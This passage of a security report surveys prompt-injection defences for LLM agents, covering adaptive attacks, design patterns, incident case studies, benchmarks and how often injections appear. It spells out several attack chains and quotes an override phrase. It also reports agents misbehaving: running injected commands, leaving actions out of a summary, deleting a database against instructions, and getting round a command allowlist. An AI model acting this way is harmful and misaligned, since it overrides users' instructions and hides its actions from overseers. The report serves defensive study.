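*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's measurements of repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, working as a coding agent. The first row below gives those results, and the second gives the results expected if the attempts were independent. The third is an invented mixture in which 37% of the test cases are immune and each attempt on the others has a 7.5% chance of succeeding.

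| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Independent attempts | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% |
| Invented mixture | 4.7% | 34.1% | 63.0% |

The mixture fits almost exactly, although other mixtures would fit too. If something like it is true, retrying an attack is useless against some set-ups and almost certain to work against the rest, and an operator can't easily tell which kind they have.

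### Filters and markers against an attacker who adapts

Researchers have often tested defences on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests are too easy. They attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed texts, scored the results and revised the texts. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the developers of most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

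Two of the 12 defences resemble precautions that operators already use. Spotlighting uses markers to show the model which text to trust, and OpenClaw's markers around outside content work similarly. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so the model does not lose track of it. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

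These results overstate the danger to a small firm in some respects. Several of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, not injections. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much effort it would take. The partners may never attract such a well-equipped attacker, but once somebody has found a way around a popular filter, less capable attackers can copy it.

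A filter can still be worth having against attackers who don't adapt to it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that rewrites incoming content before the main model reads it. Users want to keep some commands, such as those in an email titled "TODOs for the week", so the developers trained the filter on examples to compare the content with the user's request and remove only commands that don't belong. In their tests, it reduced the attack success rate from over 40% to about 2%, while the main model's performance fell by about 1%. At 2%, an attacker making independent attempts needs about 35 emails for an even chance of success, instead of one or two. The developers excluded attacks that a program optimises against the target, and they acknowledge that the most advanced of these can break all existing defences.

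### Newer models are harder to mislead with instructions

The case against relying on the model itself has weakened during 2026. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attack attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with about 18% for the earlier Opus 4.6. The security company Gray Swan ran these tests with the UK AI Security Institute. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 100 of them would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time, but the measured rate for 100 attempts was still near zero.

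Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. According to Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on Mythos 5 in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

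A result for one kind of task may not apply to another. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the figure had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. All these results are for one company's models, and most concern hostile instructions, which are only one way to mislead an agent through its data.

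### When the text alone cannot settle the question

An email may ask for a refund and say that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command, and the agent should act only if the approval is real. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that a growing share of attacks will work this way.

One study used 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. Only one email in each pair claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to reply. Two widely used injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The test was hard because the detectors were given only the email and had no information about what the user had authorised, but many email filters have the same limitation.

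Training a model to resist injections did not solve the problem either. When the user asked only for a summary, SecAlign, a version of Llama trained this way, sent an unauthorised reply to 88% of the emails that claimed authority. The ordinary Llama model did so for 54%.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had a model write emails meant to make an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a reply its user had not authorised. The model revised the emails after each failure. With up to three series of 15 attempts each, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The original emails had succeeded in fewer than 1%.

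Their argument that no policy can stop all such attacks goes as follows:

1. Consider two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the head of department approved the refund. In the other, an attacker invented the approval.
2. Since the agent has the same information in both, it must pay the refund with the same probability in both. Call this p.
3. The attack then succeeds with probability p, and the agent refuses the genuine refund with probability 1 − p. Lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

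The argument applies only if the agent cannot tell the two situations apart. It could check a payment record, verify a digital signature or ask the user, and any of these might reveal the difference. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't prove that an indistinguishable pair always exists, but they expect such cases to become more common as agents act with less supervision.

Containment involves the same trade-off. If the partners let their assistant write only to approved addresses, they set p to zero for everyone else, including new customers. The rule's advantage is that an attacker can't change p by rewriting the email.

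### Designs that do not depend on spotting the attack

The argument for containment so far assumes that defending the data channel means recognising hostile text. It need not. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to build an agent on this principle:

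| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, though a hostile request can affect the choice |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside content | Change the details of a planned action, such as the wording of an email |
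| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Two models | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools | Falsify what the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the untrusted text | Change the text that the program passes along |
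| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence steps that come before the removal |

Simon Willison proposed the two-model pattern in 2023. Suppose a partner asks the assistant to send the price list to whoever wrote Monday's enquiry:

1. The planning model sees the partner's request but not the enquiry. It decides to find the address to reply to and send the price list there.
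2. The reading model, which has no tools, extracts an address from the enquiry.
3. Ordinary software stores the address and gives the planning model only a name for it, such as ADDRESS.
4. The planning model asks the software to send the price list to ADDRESS, and the software fills in the real one.

Hostile text in the enquiry can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads it. It can still make the reading model return the wrong address, which is harmless if the agent is sending a price list but not if it is sending a year of invoices.

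CaMeL, a system that follows the code-then-execute pattern, tracks where information comes from. The planning model writes a short program, and a special interpreter runs it. Each value carries a tag recording its source and who may read it. The interpreter checks these tags before every tool call, so a policy can forbid sending invoices to an address that came from a stranger's email. This is a form of information-flow control, in which a system tags data, copies the tags to anything it derives from that data, and checks them before acting.

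Labels can miss information that leaks through a decision. If an agent sends a blank message only when an invoice exceeds $10,000, the recipient learns something about the invoice even though the agent copied nothing from it. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two leaks through such side channels.

The designs also make agents less useful and more expensive to run. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated work such as email and banking while reading hostile content. An unprotected agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an email that takes 10,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to answer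 would cost 12 cents without CaMeL and about 33 cents with it. For a firm that receives 50 emails a day, the difference would be about $11 a day.

Benchmarks may understate how much defences reduce an agent's usefulness, because their tasks rarely require the agent to decide what to do from what it reads. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of tasks that do require this, and tests eight defences on it. None combined strong protection with high usefulness and speed. Some of the defences that restrict actions tripled the running cost, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

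### An adaptive test of a rule-based defence

Filters looked strong until attackers adapted to them, and rule-based designs could fail the same way. Narisetty and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules before allowing it. A language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task, so the researchers designed an attack to persuade that model to permit a harmful action.

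| Condition | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adapted attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adapted attack did slightly worse than the standard one, perhaps because its softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The result may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The test also covered only one kind of adapted attack, and the agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that often failed at its tasks even without a defence. LaunchSafe, the company behind the study, builds security tools of this type. The result is mildly encouraging, but the test was far less demanding than the ones that defeated the filters.

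Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The agent completed 40% less of its work, a drop few operators would accept in an everyday assistant, though it might be smaller with a stronger model.

### False data that contains no instruction

Separating instructions from data does not help if the data is false. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which part of a message looks to the model like trustworthy data from one of its tools, such as a sender's name. The agent then does what its user asked, but acts on false information.

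They tested agents running on GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, with 935 ordinary injections and 108 attacks using false data. Ordinary injections succeeded only 0.2% of the time even without an added defence, and no more than 0.7% with any of the defences. False data was far more effective:

| Defence | What it does | Success of false-data attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for injections in incoming text | 50.0% |
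| AlignmentCheck | Has a model judge whether an action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Separates planning from execution | 40.7% |
| Random labels | Adds unpredictable codes to the names of data fields | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | Uses two models | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against rules | 22.2% |
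| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence on decisions | 0% |

Progent and the two less strict versions of CaMeL each let through 24 to 27 of the 108 attacks, so their ranking means little. The normal version of CaMeL might have done better without a bug that made it lose some labels. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. The strict version stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the unprotected agent. Progent completed 81.4%, a much smaller loss than in the test with the small model.

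Asking the user for approval was not a reliable remedy. Choi and colleagues also gave false data to three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. All three asked for permission before running a command, but they used the false data to explain the command. A user would have had to check the facts outside the agent to discover the problem.

The strongest evidence for containment is that Progent blocked attacks when its rules limited the detail the attacker had falsified. If the partners' assistant can send invoices only to their accountant's address, a false sender name can't redirect them. But a general-purpose sandbox contains no such rule, so somebody has to write one that reflects what the assistant reads and what it is supposed to do with it.

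So the engineering case supports putting enforceable limits before filters, but it doesn't support securing the container before the data channel. The best data-channel designs are also enforceable limits, and they cover actions that a container permits, such as forwarding invoices. A careful operator would isolate the agent and also restrict what it can do after reading a stranger's email.

Some of the Reddit advice about permissions may come from this reasoning, but the owners of the agents that NVIDIA's red team broke into relied most often on system prompts.

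### What a two-person team can install

CaMeL is not a realistic choice for most small operators, because Narisetty and colleagues class it among the systems that require rewriting the agent. FIDES, another information-flow system, requires adopting its planner. Progent can work as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools, and its code is public, but the operator would still need to check the rules Progent's model generates. DataFilter's developers have released their model for immediate use, and an operator can place it in front of any main model.

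The easiest measure is to add a clear sentence to the agent's standing instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested 100 email threads, none involving an attacker, in which a colleague asked for one authorised action and one message to an outsider that the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Such an instruction is worth adding to prevent honest mistakes, but Nasr and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on it against an attacker.

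OpenClaw's developers suggest using a separate agent to read mail, which resembles the two-model pattern. This setup protects less if the mail-reading agent passes a free-text summary to an agent with powerful tools, because the summary can repeat a hostile instruction from an email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore require strict limits on what the reading model may return.

The partners with the invoice assistant could combine several of the patterns with a modest amount of programming:

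1. A model with no tools reads each new email separately and returns one word: "invoice", "enquiry" or "other".
2. Ordinary software rejects any other answer. It files the invoices and leaves everything labelled "other" for the partners.
3. For an enquiry, another model with no tools sees only that email and the public price list, and drafts a reply. The software sends the draft to the address that the mail provider recorded for the sender.

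A hostile email could still cause the assistant to misfile it or offer a stranger an absurd discount. The sender couldn't obtain last year's invoices, because no model that reads strangers' mail could search the mailbox. But the assistant could no longer answer a customer who asks about an earlier order, so one of the partners would have to look it up.

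## What isolation and scoped credentials leave open

An attacker who misleads an agent can cause two kinds of harm. The first, such as damaging the host machine or stealing the keys to other accounts, requires access that the operator never meant the agent to use, so containment can block it. The second comes from actions the agent is permitted to take, such as sending a message, publishing a file, editing a record or giving the user a false summary. The partners with the invoice assistant lost their invoices this way.

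Containment therefore prevents most of the loss for some agents and very little for others. Four documented cases from 2025 and 2026 had quite different set-ups. Only one, involving the coding agent Cline, was a real attack. Security researchers carried out the other three, though one team confirmed that its attack worked on more than 100 real targets.

### Coding agents with a developer's full privileges

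Sentry is a service that collects error reports from software. Some developers let a coding agent read the reports and fix the faults. In June 2026 Tenet Security, a company that specialises in securing AI agents, described how a stranger could use this arrangement to run commands on a developer's machine. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, sets out the steps:

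1. The attacker finds the target's Sentry key, which is in the code of its public web pages. The key permits sending error reports and nothing else.
2. The attacker sends a fake report, formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing an error.
3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, and the agent fetches the fake report.
4. The agent runs the commands in the report with the developer's full privileges.

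The Sentry key is a scoped credential, and it worked as designed: it can be used to write reports but not to read them. Sentry documents the key as safe to publish, which was probably true while only people read the reports. Permission to write them became much more powerful once agents began to act on them.

Tenet's attack succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the commands in fake Sentry reports even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. An attacker could have used those commands to steal the credentials of a company's build system, copy its private code or break into its cloud accounts. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that an attacker could use to submit a fake report, but that count doesn't show how many of them have connected an agent to Sentry.

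Containment would have prevented most of this. An agent can usually fix a bug without the developer's cloud keys or access to other projects. If this one had run in a container with a copy of one project and a short list of permitted network addresses, the attacker would have had little to steal and few ways to send it out. The attacker could still have changed the project's code, so someone would have to review the fix before using it.

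The same limits protect against accidents. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes how a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database in 2025, despite instructions to change nothing. No attacker was involved, so even a perfect filter for hostile text would not have prevented the deletion. An agent without write access to the database could not have deleted it.

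### A restricted token and a shared cache

In December 2025 Cline's maintainers added an AI agent to sort the problem reports, called issues, that people file on its GitHub page. The agent started whenever anyone opened an issue, and it could run shell commands. Its access to GitHub was much narrower. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), it could only read the code and write to issues. Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, adds that the only secret directly exposed was a key for Anthropic's models. Khan, a security researcher, had worked out how an attacker could get from there to the tokens that Cline used to publish its software:

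1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a package. The installation runs the attacker's code, which the model never gets to inspect.
2. The agent's token prevents this code from changing the repository or publishing anything.
3. However, the repository's automated jobs share a cache, a store of files they reuse to save time. The attacker's code replaces some of those files.
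4. A nightly job that publishes test releases loads the altered files. They run alongside the publication tokens and send them to the attacker.

The tokens for test releases also worked for ordinary ones. Two of the three marketplaces Cline used tie a token to the publisher, so it covers all of that publisher's products. On the third, npm, Cline published test and ordinary releases as the same package.

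Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply, and published his findings on 9 February. He said in a statement in the AI Incident Database that he had tested the attack only on a copy of the repository. But the copy was public, and somebody else found it. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted issue from 28 January that used Khan's technique on the real repository.

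Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes of Khan's article and replaced its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February an unknown person used the token that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. That version remained the current release for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

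The added software was legitimate and the rest of the release was unchanged. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration. Someone with worse intentions could have used the same token to send malware to developers. The link between the January issue and the stolen token is inferred, since Bargury could not recover the attacker's scripts. Khan calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious route but did not confirm that the attacker used it.

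The agent's token protected everything it covered, but the attack succeeded because a more powerful job trusted files that the agent could change. Khan recommended removing the agent's ability to run commands and edit files, keeping shared caches out of release jobs, and using separate tokens for test releases. The first measure would have stopped the attack at its first step, and the maintainers would have lost little, because an agent can sort issues without a shell. An egress rule on the nightly job might also have kept the tokens from reaching the attacker, though code running there could have tried to send them through GitHub itself.

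Meta has proposed a rule of thumb called the Agents Rule of Two. As Help Net Security describes it, an agent working without human approval may meet at most two of the lethal trifecta's three conditions. Cline's agent nearly followed this rule, since it read strangers' text and could reach the internet but had almost no private data of its own. Anyone applying the rule would also have to count the private data held by other programs that use the agent's files.

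The mistake with the npm token is evidence against the idea that credentials are easy to inspect. Cline checked its work on npm's page of tokens for the organisation, which listed none as active, but the exposed token did not appear on that page. Cline has since changed its npm publishing to support OpenID Connect, a system that can issue an automated job a short-lived credential for each release, so there is no permanent token to steal or forget. StepSecurity points out that legitimate Cline releases have a signed record linking them to their source code, and the unauthorised one did not. If npm had refused any Cline release without that record, the stolen token would have been useless.

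### Reviewing code with access to every project

Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service where teams store code, review proposed changes and release software. Microsoft also provides a server that lets an AI agent do these things with the credentials of whoever runs the agent. In July 2026, Manifold Security demonstrated an attack on a reviewer's agent. *Invisible Ink* (2026), an article by the security vendor Secure.com, describes the attack in detail.

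The attacker had access to one project and submitted a change to its code. The change's description contained instructions in a hidden comment, which a browser does not display but the agent receives in full. When the reviewer asked the agent to check the change, the agent approved it, started a release in a project the attacker had no rights to, and posted the contents of a confidential page in a comment the attacker could read. It left all this out of its summary, as the hidden instructions directed. Manifold got the same result with Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Microsoft had acknowledged the report but not released a fix by 22 July.

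The reviewer's credentials permitted every one of these actions. A sandbox on the reviewer's laptop would not have stopped them, because the agent acted inside Azure DevOps. Egress control would not have helped either, because the attacker collected the confidential text from the same service. Microsoft had put markers around untrusted text only in the tools that return release logs and wiki pages, so the description reached the model without them.

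A narrower token would have helped a great deal. Secure.com recommends limiting the agent's token to the project under review, which would have blocked the release in the other project. If the confidential page was also outside the project under review, the agent could not have read it. The attacker could already see the project under review, so a comment copying its contents would have revealed little. Secure.com also advises loading only the tools that a review needs. *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from the British government department Defra, explains that administrators can restrict the agent to certain areas of the service, such as repositories or wikis.

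Even then, the agent could have approved the attacker's change. A team can prevent that by leaving approval to a person, but the person would need to read the change itself, because the agent's summary might be part of the attack.

### Approved addresses that pass data on

The partners' invoices left through an approved address. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's emails and documents, had a similar problem in 2025. In an attack called EchoLeak, researchers at Aim Labs got one email past Microsoft's injection filter and had Copilot put private data into the address of an image (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). The user's software loaded the image automatically, so the user did not have to click anything.

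Microsoft had restricted Copilot's answers to loading content from a list of allowed sites. The image address was on a Microsoft domain on that list, and a Microsoft service there fetched the attacker's address on Copilot's behalf. The data therefore got out even though the list worked as configured.

Copilot could have exposed anything in its context. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Aim Labs reported it in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

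Stricter egress control would have broken this chain. Microsoft could have kept off the list any service that forwards requests, or stopped Copilot's answers from loading images automatically. Customers could do neither, because Microsoft ran the service. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that they did not need to do anything to get the fix.

Another demonstration, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it was connected to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions to find private data in the inbox and visit a web address that included the data. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The request came from the provider's servers and never crossed the customer's network, so the customer's firewall couldn't block it, and their browser and monitoring software might have no trace of it.

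Approving a tool carries the same risk as approving an address. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* reports an example from Microsoft in which a finance agent uses an outside service to look up invoice details. The service keeps its name and visible summary, but the description the model reads now includes an instruction to attach data on unpaid invoices to each request. The user sees the task finish normally. Microsoft (2026) advises companies to approve tool providers individually and enable only the tools an agent needs. That avoids the risk from unneeded tools, but the finance agent needs this one, so the company would also have to notice that its description had changed.

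### What would have stopped each attack

| Case | What came in | What the agent could do | What worked as designed | Actual or possible loss | What would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 (demonstration) | An email | Read the organisation's emails and documents, and write answers that load images | The list of approved sites | No known loss; potentially anything in Copilot's context | No approved site that forwards requests |
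| Cline, early 2026 (real attack) | The title of a GitHub issue | Run commands, read code and write to issues | The agent's GitHub token | A publication token, and an unauthorised release for eight hours | No shell for the issue-sorting agent, or no shared cache in release jobs |
| Agentjacking, June 2026 (researchers' tests, some on real targets) | A fake error report | Anything the developer could do | The write-only Sentry key | Potentially credentials, private code and cloud accounts | A container without the developer's keys, plus egress control |
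| Azure DevOps, July 2026 (demonstration) | Hidden text in a proposed change | Anything the reviewer could do, in several projects | The reviewer's credentials | In the test, a confidential page and a release | A token for one project, with fewer tools |

The four cases support containment, even though the attacks succeeded. Limiting what the agent could do or where data could go would have stopped or greatly reduced the harm in each case, without anyone having to recognise the hostile text.

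However, a container alone would have prevented most of the harm only in the agentjacking case. The Cline agent was already running on GitHub's service, not somebody's laptop, and the other two attacks took place inside online accounts. Isolation software can also have flaws, and Help Net Security mentions recent ones in two popular coding tools.

The useful limits also depended on each agent's job. To choose them, an operator would have had to ask which strangers could write to the agent and what the agent could do in response. An operator who checked only whether the token was restricted would have found nothing wrong with Cline's issue-sorting agent.

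Four published cases can't show how much containment reduces losses overall. Researchers have little reason to write about an injection that failed because the agent had no useful permissions, so these cases probably make containment look weaker than it is.

### Tests of safeguards in coding agents

Controlled tests avoid this problem because researchers can run the same attack with a safeguard on and off. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents this way: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. All six used the same language model, GLM-5.2, so differences between them came mainly from the surrounding software.

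The researchers wrote 23 programming tasks and placed hostile material where the agent would come across it, such as in documentation or a tool's description. The material usually presented a harmful action as a routine step. Automatic checks measured how much of the legitimate work the agent did and how many of the attacker's aims it fulfilled. The researchers scheduled 2,500 trials, ten for each combination of task, agent and setting.

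| Safeguard | Attacker's aims fulfilled, safeguard off | Safeguard on | Work checks passed, safeguard off | Safeguard on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
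| Limits on external tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Treating the project's own files as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Approval of actions by a second model | 95.6% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 77.1% |
| Injection filter (gptme only) | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

Each safeguard was tested on its own tasks and attacks, so the rows are not a ranking. The list of forbidden commands, for example, did very well against attacks the researchers had fixed in advance, but an attacker who knew the list could look for a harmful command it left out.

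Network isolation stopped nearly every attack, but it also blocked a lot of legitimate work, almost all of which required network access. In one task, the agent had to download a package, and installing it also sent data to the attacker. Closing the network reduced the share of the attacker's aims that Claude Code fulfilled from all to none, but it also prevented Claude Code from finishing the installation. A rule that allowed access only to the package registry might have permitted the download and blocked the leak, as long as the registry itself could not pass data on.

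Some safeguards have almost no downside. When the list of forbidden commands was enabled, the agents did slightly more of their legitimate work, partly because the attacks had been disrupting it. For example, two agents had been copying secret signing keys into reports, which made the reports invalid.

The effect varied widely between agents, which the averages don't show. Limits on file locations cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme. The same kind of limit left the rate at 97.5% in Claude Code and prevented only one of 37 successful attacks in Qwen Code. An operator could confirm that the setting was on and still get no protection from these attacks.

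Lists of permitted commands failed because a permitted program can be used to run one that isn't, a problem that also applies to the Cline case. In one trial, Qwen Code refused to run an unauthorised program directly, then ran it through a Python interpreter that was on the list. It passed every check on its work and also did everything the attacker wanted. The task didn't require the program, since Qwen Code completed the same work without it in another trial. IBM's testers got past a GitHub assistant's list of permitted commands in much the same way.

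Even with limits on external tools, the attacker could still achieve more than half of its aims, partly because some of the tools the agent kept could change protected records. This is the benchmark's clearest measurement of permitted harm, although it comes from only three tasks.

Requiring approval for actions had mixed results. The researchers used a second language model instead of a person to approve or refuse them. With this review, Qwen Code fulfilled none of the attacker's aims but passed only half of the checks on its work. Codex CLI passed 95.4% of the checks but still fulfilled 81.7% of the attacker's aims. The agents may have asked for approval of different actions.

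The injection filter barely helped. It scanned tool results for obvious signs of an attack, but these attacks looked like ordinary instructions for the job. Only one agent had a filter that the researchers could switch on and off, so the result is weak evidence about filters in general.

The benchmark has other limits. Its services were simulated, and a different model might have resisted more of the attacks. It also covers only programming, so it can't show how much containment would protect an assistant that handles a firm's mail. The protection could be much weaker, because a coding agent can often work on a copy of one project, while a mail assistant has to see the mailbox, which may be the most valuable thing the firm has.

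An operator may also have to switch the safeguards on. Zhu and colleagues checked 40 coding agents for ten security features, one of which, automatic approval, is a convenience that removes protection. They confirmed 205 cases in which an agent had a feature, and in 109 of these it was off by default. Thirty of the 31 read-only modes were off by default. They could not establish whether any of the 13 agents whose code is not public had an injection filter.

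## How often attacks arrive through data

Most safeguards take time or money, or make the agent less useful, so whether to add one depends partly on how often people try the attack it stops. During 2026 several groups searched for hostile text on the web, on GitHub and in the traffic of companies that use AI. They found thousands of instructions written for AI systems, but few that would have seriously harmed an operator. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for email, the channel that matters most to the two partners with the invoice assistant.

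### Instructions planted on web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A program looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". Many pages with these phrases only discuss injections, so the researchers checked the matches and kept 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387.

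Dividing that total by 1.2 billion gives the often-quoted rate of about 13 per million pages. That rate is too high because it includes the additional finds from Censys and Shodan and counts some pages more than once. In Common Crawl alone, about 8 pages in a million contained an injection.

More than half of the 15,387 injections were meant to make a model produce useless output, such as a string of random numbers. About 4,100 were instructions to AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to make bots reveal themselves. Promotions for a product, a website or a job candidate appeared in 1,521. Only 157 contained harmful commands, such as one to delete a database, and 13 contained requests for secrets. Some injections had more than one purpose.

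Google reported similar results in April 2026 from its own search of Common Crawl. Its researchers searched for known phrases, had a Gemini model judge the intent of each match, then reviewed the results by hand. They mostly found pranks, attempts to influence AI recommendations, and text meant to keep AI agents away. One site sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were crude. Google saw little use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

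Google also found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler later found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into paying cryptocurrency.

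### An agent that reads 1,000 pages a day

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 pages a day, picked at random from the web addresses that Khodayari and colleagues searched. How long it would go, on average, before meeting an injection depends on what counts as one:

| What the agent meets | Pages found | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Any injection, at the often-quoted 13 per million | – | 78 days |
| A page with any injection | 9,676 | 124 days |
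| A page that promotes a product, site or person | 1,257 | 2.6 years |
| A page with a harmful command or a request for secrets | At most 151 | 22 years |

The last two page counts include finds from Censys and Shodan, so the true waits would be longer still.

In tests, models also rarely followed the injections they read. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of the injections. Small models followed the injected instruction in 4.2% of trials, and proprietary models did so in 0.6%. At 0.6%, an agent that met an injected page every 124 days would follow one about every 57 years. Many agents would never receive at least 5,408 of the 12,075 injections in Common Crawl, because those were in headers, the technical information that a server sends before the page itself.

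These figures are reassuring only for an agent that reads pages at random, because the 9,676 pages belonged to just 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the sample. Most agents might therefore go years without encountering an injection, but one that regularly uses an affected site could encounter them every day. Injections were rarer on the most popular sites, but some popular job-listing and shopping sites had relatively high rates, and people might well send agents there.

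A crawl also misses a lot. Common Crawl doesn't log in to websites, so it contains no private messages and little social media. A site can show hostile text only to AI agents and send the crawler an ordinary page. The phrase list would miss most injections in other languages and any with new wording. The pages also date from October 2025, a month before Steinberger first published OpenClaw, so attackers had fewer personal agents to target.

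Injections can be far more common where people know that an AI system will read their text. A study of résumé screening, cited by Nakibly and Babo in the GitHub study described below, found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés. That is more than 1,000 times the rate for web pages, presumably because every applicant has something to gain and can guess that an AI system will read the application.

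### Hidden text on GitHub

GitHub is a better test than the open web because strangers' text there often reaches agents with real privileges. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examines how often people hide text for those agents. It covers 142.7 million issues, pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and comments, including every public issue and pull request from June to September 2026 and a less complete archive going back to August 2025. Nakibly and Babo looked for hidden text in HTML comments, which GitHub does not display but most agents receive.

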